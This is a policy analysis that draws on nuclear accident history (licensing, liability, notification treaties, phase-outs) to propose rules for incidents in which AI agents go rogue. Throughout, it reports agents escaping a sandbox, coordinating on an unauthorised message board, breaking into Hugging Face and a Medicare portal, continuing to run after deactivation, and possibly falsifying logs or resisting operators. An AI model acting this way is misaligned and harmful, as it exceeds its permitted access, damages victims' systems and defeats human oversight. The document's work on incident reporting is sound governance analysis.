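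Any such licence would need a test that the company could pass or fail. Hatz describes proposals for "affirmative safety", under which developers would have to show that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, as reactor owners do. Reactor engineers can calculate how a core heats up when a pipe breaks, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate how likely agents are to break out of a sandbox.

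### Operators, rivals and substitutes

Dozens of companies owned the 72 reactors operating in the United States in 1979, while only a handful train frontier models. So few companies could be easier for a regulator to watch, and could organise among themselves more easily. But AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas INPO's members seldom competed. A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, its chief executive was in Washington pressing for the fast rollout of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

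Theoretical work on technology races gives further reason to doubt that competitors will restrain themselves. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues found races between closely matched rivals particularly dangerous. In their model, spending on safety can increase the risk because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

Military rivalry did not prevent the 1986 conventions, partly because the superpowers could leave nuclear weapons out of the binding duty to report accidents. Power reactors and warheads are separate objects, usually under separate managers. But the same AI model can both write advertisements and look for weaknesses in a navy's software, so exempting military AI would leave much more outside a treaty.

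Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China found that sharing complex safety technology requires a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing secrets. Warning a rival about an accident reveals less, which may be why countries agree to it more easily.

Substitutes matter most when a country considers giving up a technology. Gas plants can replace the electricity from reactors, so Germany and Italy could close their reactors without losing power, although doing so raised costs and air pollution. AI has partial substitutes, such as human labour, older models and ordinary software, but companies use it for so many kinds of work that a ban would affect most of the economy.

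A country could more easily ban the development of frontier models and keep using foreign ones. Italy similarly imported electricity from France, much of it nuclear, after closing its own reactors. A country without a frontier developer would lose little from such a ban, but the ban would not protect it from agents that escape elsewhere.

### Finding the cause and repairing it

Investigators eventually found the physical causes of all three reactor accidents, and owners could install fixes, such as redesigned control rods, at similar plants. OpenAI could likewise fix the flaws in its server and stop sharing logins.

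The agents' willingness to attack is harder to repair. The summer's investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how training produced it, and METR has since called for independent investigations of such causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

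OpenAI states in its technical report that it trained the research model while agents could use the unauthorised message board and reach the internet. The model may have learned then that such shortcuts work, though the overlap in time does not prove it.

Reactor accidents were also hard to explain. Nobody knew how much of the core at Three Mile Island had melted until years after the accident, and INSAG took six years to correct its account of Chernobyl. METR thinks a full investigation of an AI incident might take weeks or months. A developer can also replace a model for all its customers in a day, whereas the NRC and plant owners spent years on repairs after 1979. But reactors of one design run for decades, while developers replace their models every few months, so an explanation of one model's behaviour may not hold for the next.

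### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

Hatz searched for research that draws on nuclear history to advise on AI governance and found 43 works. The review sorts them into four areas:

- the early years of nuclear technology, including failed plans for international control in the 1940s
- international security and strategy, such as deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, above all the idea of an "IAEA for AI"
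- domestic safety regulation, including licensing, incident reporting and liability

Most of this work is about bombs, arms races and treaties. Only the last area, which is relatively new, draws mainly on civil reactors and other safety-critical industries. Hatz finds it quite optimistic because its researchers think AI rules can build on proven methods.

Critics argue that nuclear technology and AI are too different for the comparison to help. Hatz lists their reasons: nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy; AI is digital and hard to detect; private companies lead its development; experts disagree about its risks; and it changes quickly and unpredictably. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

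Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the cases differ. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing rivalry between states, and warnings such as the 1946 American plan for international control, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving up control of a technology. The review's selection somewhat favours this conclusion, because it excluded works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations.

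This reply works for borrowing ideas but is weaker for forecasts. A regulator can borrow the idea of resident inspectors without believing that AI is like uranium. But a prediction that governments will react to an AI accident as they did to Three Mile Island depends on the two situations being alike in ways that affect politics, such as who is frightened, who pays and whether voters can do without the technology.

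Kierans and colleagues answer the critics differently, by comparing AI with nuclear power stations instead of nuclear weapons. They argue that centralised control and clear physical limits are features of the bomb and so don't count against a comparison with civil reactors. This answers some objections, since private companies ran most American reactors and experts have argued over the dangers of nuclear power since the 1950s. It doesn't answer objections about the speed of AI development or the breadth of its uses. Akhil Bhardwaj, like the former OpenAI employee David Robinson, argues for copying the nuclear power industry's habits (*AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*).

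### Who pays after a reactor accident

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the defendant was careless. Most countries with nuclear power have special liability rules for reactor accidents. Liability is strict, so the operator must pay even if it took every precaution. It is also exclusive, so victims can claim only from the operator, not from the company that built the reactor or supplied a faulty part. The total amount and the time allowed for claims are usually limited, and the operator must hold insurance or similar funds to cover its liability.

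The Paris Convention of 1960, mainly for western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, for countries anywhere, spread this pattern. Under the Paris system, the operator's cover must reach at least €700 million, its government adds at least €500 million, and the member states together add at least €300 million (Tran 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*). The total of €1.5 billion is less than 1 per cent of what the Japanese government expected Fukushima to cost. Claims for property damage generally expire after ten years, but many members now allow 30 years for injuries because radiation can cause cancer long after an accident.

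The American law is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would cover only $50 million to $65 million per reactor, far less than a serious accident could cost, so companies were reluctant to build. The government therefore promised to pay for damage above that amount, up to a limit. Congress later replaced most of the public money with a levy that every reactor owner must pay after a serious accident anywhere in the country. Aashishreddy credits the levy with giving owners a financial reason to watch one another. Together the insurance and the levy now provide about $16 billion.

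Under the act, state law decides questions of fault, and operators give up their usual defences only if the NRC classes an accident as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so Tran simplifies in describing the act as imposing strict liability. The NRC decided that Three Mile Island was not such an occurrence, but insurers still gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days, without waiting for proof of negligence.

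The compulsory insurance was too small for Fukushima. Japanese law gave TEPCO sole, unlimited liability but required only 120 billion yen of cover per site. The government had to provide the rest of the money and took control of the company in 2012. Exclusive liability also protected the reactors' manufacturers, and a Tokyo court dismissed a suit against General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi. Germany and Austria had objected to exclusive liability when governments were drafting the Paris Convention, because it can let a negligent supplier escape liability.

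### Copying nuclear liability for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes nearly the same rules for developers of frontier models. The rules would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have done so. Developers would bear limited, strict and exclusive liability to outsiders and would have to insure against it.

The compulsory insurance addresses a gap in ordinary liability. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Insurers would have money at stake, so Trout expects them to model the risks, monitor developers, advise on prevention and even lobby for stricter rules, but does not regard any of this as a substitute for regulation.

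Cameron notes that in the July incident OpenAI ran the test, another company supplied the flawed server software, and Hugging Face controlled the systems the agents entered. Trout's rule of exclusive liability would simplify such a case by giving an outside victim one company to claim from. The rule is harder to apply when a small company adapts a model whose weights anyone can download. Tran doubts that such companies could bear the cost, or that lawmakers could easily decide who should.

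The limit on liability is harder to defend for AI. Lawmakers capped it for reactors because a serious accident could cost more than the owner was worth. OpenAI has sought investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it could compensate victims of most accidents in full. A cap would be justified only for disasters costing more than that, and Tran warns that if public money covered the damage above the cap, companies would keep the profits while taxpayers bore the losses.

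Insurers may also refuse to sell the cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes them as withdrawing from AI risks. In October Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Its insurance had already not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). If insurance were compulsory but nobody offered it, the rule would amount to a ban. The United States faced the same problem with reactors in 1957, and the government solved it by sharing the risk.

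Two other proposals try to build an insurance market first. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the federal government run a pricing exercise for the most severe AI risks, as it has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, that would enforce standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool safety research. This would combine peer reviews like INPO's with a financial penalty for bad practice, but competing developers would have to show one another their mistakes.

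Liability has more political support in Washington than licensing does. The Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Eastland expects disputes over who should pay.

### Proving what caused the harm

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a victim must still show that the accident caused the harm. Aashishreddy argues that nuclear liability worked because the causal chain from reactor to injury is clear, while an AI model might contribute to a biological attack, for example, through several steps taken by other people. The suggested remedies are transparency rules, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened, and legal presumptions in the victim's favour.

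The nuclear half of this argument is only partly true. The cause of an evacuation or a contaminated field is obvious, but the cause of a cancer rarely is. About 2,000 people sued over illnesses they blamed on Three Mile Island. In 1996 a federal judge rejected ten test cases because the plaintiffs could not show that they had received large enough doses, and an appeals court agreed.

Rogue agents may be easier to deal with than misuse in this respect, because the developer's own system causes the damage without a criminal in between. After OpenAI came forward, investigators could match its records with Hugging Face's log and reconstruct the attack almost step by step. Such a reconstruction depends on the developer identifying itself and keeping honest records, and on agents not falsifying the logs.

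Victims who rely on ordinary law face further obstacles. English hacking law, like American law, requires a person who intended the break-in, so it has the same gap, Cameron explains. A negligence claim would require Hugging Face to prove a duty of care, a breach, causation, foreseeable harm and a recoverable loss. OpenAI has said publicly that it expects agents to compromise companies more often, which may make a negligence claim over a future attack easier because OpenAI could hardly call that attack unforeseeable.

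Voluntary promises could also count against a developer in court. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found the owner negligent anyway, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a developer that failed to monitor its agents could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors also failed to. The White House accord might then have some legal effect even though it is non-binding, because a court could treat its promises as evidence of what a reasonable developer does.

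## What the history implies for a rogue-agent incident at one country's lab

Governments could respond to an incident worse than July's by licensing AI development, agreeing on a treaty to warn and help each other, halting the technology at home, or putting it under international control. Reactor accidents have led to stricter licensing, two treaties and several national phase-outs, each under particular conditions, but never to international control.

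### Licensing

Reactors in the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan already needed official approval when the three accidents happened, so governments tightened existing rules. The NRC could stop issuing licences in 1979 because companies could not run a reactor without one. No American agency issues permits to train or test AI models.

The 1957 fire at Windscale, in a British reactor that made plutonium for bombs, is the best precedent for introducing licensing where none existed. Two years later, parliament passed Britain's first reactor licensing law, and the government set up an inspectorate to enforce it. But Britain was then building its first commercial reactors, so ministers would soon have needed such a law anyway. The law also exempted the government's own atomic sites, including Windscale.

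Rules would therefore probably tighten fastest where someone already enforces them, above all in the European Union. In the United States, compulsory reports and audits are more likely than licences because legislators have already drafted rules for them. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on oversight of frontier developers. According to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, they took its core from a seven-week-old discussion draft, so the break-in may have hastened the bill but did not inspire it. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in applying that law to matter well beyond the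 state.

A licence to develop AI would need a new federal regulator, which Congress would probably create only after an incident that hurt many Americans, and only if someone had the bill ready. An incident regime would be a smaller step. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes one in three phases, modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research:

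- **Preparation.** Before releasing a model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident, even if it harms nobody.
- **Rapid response.** The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates containment if necessary.
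- **Hardening defences.** The agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and the company's documents, and can order all relevant developers to change their procedures.

The power to order changes at every developer is close to backfitting. The weak point is the national security case, because a company that claims less in its case has less to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release, which would make the regime much like licensing. As written, the regime covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have covered the research model that did most of the damage in July. Ortega notes that developers could write cases for internal use too.

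### A treaty on warnings and help

Several conditions helped governments agree on the two treaties in 1986. Neighbouring countries had measured the fallout themselves, the IAEA already had guidelines to build on, neither treaty required much of governments, and the superpowers could leave weapons out of the binding duty to report accidents. Governments with nuclear industries also preferred a treaty about Soviet secrecy to one about the safety of their own reactors.

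Some of these conditions hold for AI. Agents have entered systems in other countries, a warning system would be cheap, and Washington has already proposed one to Beijing. But governments have no agreed text like the guidelines of 1984 and 1985. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus even on what an AI "incident" is. If governments first settled this in non-binding guidelines, a serious cross-border incident could plausibly lead to a convention within a year. Without such guidelines, a convention would probably take several years. Both estimates are based almost entirely on one case.

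*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a broader "conditional" treaty that would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Judging by the negotiations in Vienna, governments would drop military coverage first.

### A national halt

Permanent phase-outs happened where opponents of nuclear power had already organised and a party that agreed with them was in government or posed an electoral threat to it. Neither the American nor the Chinese government faces such a party over AI. A ban on frontier development is more likely in a country with no frontier developer, where it would have little effect, good or bad.

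Temporary halts depend less on party politics. The NRC issued no new full-power licences for 17 months after Three Mile Island, and China approved no new reactors for about 19 months after Fukushima. Both governments only had to stop signing permits. AI has no such permits, so a government that wants to pause it has to use some other law, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when its export controls took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law in 2023, when its order led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. After a bad incident, a short halt of one model or one company's products is therefore much more likely than a halt of AI development.

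### International control

The most ambitious attempt to put nuclear technology under international control came before any power reactor existed. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all nuclear activity that could lead to weapons, starting with the mines. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping the veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

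The IAEA was a much smaller undertaking. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and it began work in 1957. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert material from civil plants to weapons, but the plants remain under national control. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and draw attention away from its military uses. In Röhrlich's account, governments chose the controls they could agree on, even when others would have been harder to evade.

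No accident has moved reactors out of national control. Gorbachev's 1986 suggestion of international safety checks was not adopted that summer, and neither was Amano's 2011 plan for random inspections. The one serious proposal for international ownership followed a war and came from the only country that had the bomb at the time. Hatz reports that some researchers contrast the united response to Hiroshima with today's disagreement about AI risks. Röhrlich considers that account of the 1940s too simple, because several founders of the nuclear order doubted that anyone could stop the bomb from spreading.

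Calls for a global body continue. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a working group whose two leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge, proposes a system centred on the United Nations, and China has suggested a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In September 2026 the heads of AI companies asked the United Nations to regulate their technology. An accident might help create such a body, but the IAEA's history suggests that it would collect information and set standards while the laboratories remained under national control.

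### A draft duty to notify

The 1986 notification convention is short enough to adapt to AI article by article.

| | 1986 convention | Draft for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety | Agents enter outside systems without permission or escape a sandbox, whether or not they do harm |
| Who notifies whom | The state tells affected states and the IAEA | The developer tells its government and the victim; the government tells affected states and a central office |
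| Time limit | "Forthwith" | 24 hours from discovery for the developer, then 24 hours for its government |
| Data | Cause, size and likely course of the release; weather; measurements | Model and task; systems entered; logs and network addresses; stolen keys; whether agents are still running |
| Contact points | One in each state, open at all hours | The same, plus one at each frontier developer |
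| Military systems | Military reactors covered; weapons voluntary | Agents run by armed forces voluntary; all tests by commercial developers covered |

The trigger for notification matters most, because governments left "radiological safety significance" undefined in 1986 and can still cite the term to justify silence. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tested them on ten incidents. The criteria call for escalation, even before any harm occurs, when a developer loses control of an AI system, when model weights escape, or when a system helps with weapons of mass destruction. They borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization, to which countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

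Gomez and colleagues argue that such early reports are justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the risk and the damage. The last condition held in July, when OpenAI had the agents' records and Hugging Face had the evidence of the attack. Gomez and colleagues also found that California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require reports only after harm has happened.

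The draft starts with the developer because the 1986 convention binds only states, and a government cannot pass on what companies have not told it. According to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, no federal rule requires American companies to report incidents with models they use internally. There is also no body that receives warnings about AI incidents and passes them on, as the IAEA does for nuclear accidents. The international network of government AI safety institutes, which began meeting in 2024, might be able to do this.

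Ortega's 24-hour limit comes from older industries. American nuclear plants must notify the NRC within 1 to 24 hours, depending on the severity of the event. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI allows more time, with two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

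The military exemption is the hardest part of the draft to write. The July test measured hacking skill, which interests armed forces, so a government could keep such a test secret by calling it defence work. The draft therefore exempts only agents that armed forces run themselves. Governments with military contracts at AI companies might still refuse to sign.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, reviewed the American state laws and the EU rules after the summer's incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations:

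1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

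The draft includes the recommendations on near misses and internal use, and depends on those on tracing agents and preserving data. The demands for investigation and repair go further than the 1986 treaties, which give nobody the power to investigate an accident or order changes. Domestic law would have to provide those powers.

The case for safe harbours became stronger in November, when California sued OpenAI and cited the roughly 80 incidents the company had admitted to investigators. Other developers may conclude that they are better off counting fewer incidents. But a broad safe harbour could shield a company that had ignored its own alerts for weeks. A narrower one could protect reporting without excusing the conduct that led to the incident.

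### The Medicare breach under the draft

In the early hours of 19 June in Canberra (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into Medicare's statistics portal after failing to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament in November.

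OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. Under the draft, OpenAI would have had to tell the American government and Services Australia, which runs Medicare, by 13 August, and the American government would have had to tell the Australian government by 14 August. Instead, OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia on 10 September. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

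Under the draft, Australia would therefore have received a warning about four weeks earlier, and a 24-hour contact point would have saved most of the nine days. The draft would not have shortened the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI found the breach, because a deadline that runs from discovery puts no pressure on a company to look.

The first notice would probably have contained much the same information. OpenAI's email already explained how the agent got in, identified the files it had read, and said the company had found no sign of access to patients' records. Even so, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September. A duty to answer follow-up questions promptly, like the one in Article 6 of the 1986 convention,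 might have helped more than a longer first message.

Under the 1986 wording, Washington could have stayed silent about the breach. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive", so an American official could have argued in good faith that the breach had no significance for Australia's safety. The draft rules out that argument because unauthorised entry is enough to trigger the duty to notify.

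### The July break-in under the draft

A rule that applied only when agents crossed a border might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI is in San Francisco and Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, although developers all over the world use its platform. The draft counts any escape from a sandbox, whether or not the agents cross a border.

OpenAI's first report would have been due in late May, when one of its teams noticed agents leaving notes for one another and reaching the internet. Another would have been due by 5 July, the day after responders recognised a serious intrusion into the server. That would have given the government two days to ask questions before OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and six days before the attack began on 11 July.

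Nuclear plants already report failures of this kind. Ortega cites an American plant that notified the NRC in 2024 because its secondary containment had stopped working for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the core was in danger. But a report helps only if its reader understands it, as the NRC's handling of the Davis-Besse event showed. The report of 5 July would have come from a company whose own incident leaders had not yet understood what the message board meant.

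The draft would have made little difference after the attack. OpenAI did not know that it had anything to report until an alert on 19 July, so its report would have been due on 20 July, the day it told Hugging Face anyway. A central office could have asked every developer to search its logs after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, much as the IAEA asked its members about ruthenium in 2017. Covino and colleagues propose that AI and cloud companies detect hostile agents through an exchange, and that agents dealing with critical infrastructure carry permanent identifiers. Identifiers would help with careless developers, but agents that falsify their logs might also try to hide who runs them.

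Most of the draft's benefit in July therefore comes from reporting near misses, which existing laws hardly require. California said that even the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

### Deaths abroad

Reactor accidents offer no precedent for an AI agent that kills identifiable people in another country. The 31 people who died within months of the Chernobyl explosion were all in the Soviet Union, and any deaths farther away can only be estimated statistically.

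Australia's reaction to a breach that injured nobody suggests how an affected government might respond. It set up a taskforce and an inquiry that will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027. After deaths, a government would probably also block the developer's products, as Italy did over a much smaller complaint, and demand compensation, which the 1986 treaties do not provide. Deaths could also bring the incident within the definitions in California, New York and Illinois. These predictions are a guess from one country's response to a minor breach, and a smaller country that depends on American technology or protection might do much less.

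### Concealment by the home state

The two best-known cases of concealment had different outcomes. The Soviet Union hid the Chernobyl accident for almost three days, but then admitted it and asked for a treaty. Governments adopted two new treaties five months after the accident. When ruthenium spread over Europe in 2017, Russia denied any accident, and no new rules followed.

A concealed AI incident would probably resemble the ruthenium case, because victims would have trouble proving where the agents came from. A whistleblower or a leaked log could reveal the source, and a government that had to admit the truth might accept a warning treaty as an easy way to repair its reputation. Two cases are too few to show whether exposure was the deciding factor. Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West in 1986, which may have mattered as much as the embarrassment.

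### Agents that keep running

If agents kept running after discovery, governments would have to contain them before arguing about rules. Even in July, a day after announcing that it had deactivated its research model, OpenAI found another version running.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response into containment, which cuts AI systems off from the computers, networks and power they need, and neutralisation, which permanently removes the threat. Lifting containment too early could bring the danger back, because systems may have left dormant copies elsewhere. For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers, like a reactor scram. If a system deliberately resisted its operators, the response would escalate gradually, in the worst case to shutting down power grids. Gruetzemacher largely sets aside geopolitics, but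 notes that containment abroad would require either cooperation or violating another country's sovereignty.

In such an emergency, help would matter as much as warnings, and the best-qualified helper would probably be the company whose agents had escaped. The Assistance Convention protects foreign helpers from prosecution and lawsuits over their work. An AI version would need to state that this protection covers the company's help but not the escape, or the company could invoke it when victims sued.

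Fukushima is the closest nuclear case, because three reactors were still out of control while governments were offering help. Japan arranged that help directly with its allies and never invoked the Assistance Convention. In a fast emergency, officials may rely on people they already know, so joint exercises could help more than a well-drafted treaty. But this is one disaster in a rich country with close allies, and the lesson may not apply to a poor country without them.

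### Whether to prepare rules in advance

The strongest argument for having drafts ready is how quickly governments acted when they had them, after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

Public attention is also hard to predict. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, and American policymakers barely reacted. The post suggests that the July break-in got more attention partly because AI companies called it important. A person directed the Mexican attack, so it was not a rogue-agent incident. But the contrast suggests that legislators cannot count on the worst incident to create an opening for legislation, and may have little time to act when an opening comes.

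The objection to preparing a draft in advance is that its writers have to guess what the accident will be like. SB 53 was in force before July and did not clearly cover the break-in. Even the 1985 guidelines included a practical test that would not have required Moscow to warn Sweden. Politics can also weaken a draft before anyone needs it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and signed the narrower SB 53, which Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now calls a mistake. Testing drafts against past incidents, as Gomez and colleagues did, finds only the gaps that an incident has already revealed.

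Others worry more about how a frightened public would react. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, warns that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust and lead to rules that stifle innovation, as in the backlash against nuclear power. It cites a statistical association between Three Mile Island and a 72 per cent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and says that countries were over 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl. It adds that the shortage of nuclear power now holds back AI. The estimated deaths from pollution after Germany closed its nuclear plants strengthen the argument, because they show that the reaction to an accident can do more harm than the accident.

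But the comparison overstates what accidents did to nuclear power. American reactor orders had collapsed about five years before Three Mile Island, so a before-and-after figure cannot isolate the accident's effect. Germany's phase-out, another CNAS example, followed a law from 2002. Demand for AI is growing quickly, and investors bought Anthropic's shares in November despite the July break-in. A disaster with many deaths might frighten them more, so the months since July are a weak test of the theory.

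The two camps also agree more than their rhetoric suggests. The full article, published by Just Security, calls for a central system for reporting AI incidents, government experts who can test models, and response plans that officials and companies agree on beforehand. GovAI and Ortega want much the same. The camps differ mainly over binding powers to investigate developers and order changes. CNAS would regard those powers as a risk if legislators wrote them in a panic.

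The NRC's ten-mile evacuation rule corrected a real failure while opposition was weak, but it also unintentionally gave governors power over new plants. An emergency AI law could reduce the risk of similar unintended effects by requiring legislators to review it on a set date.
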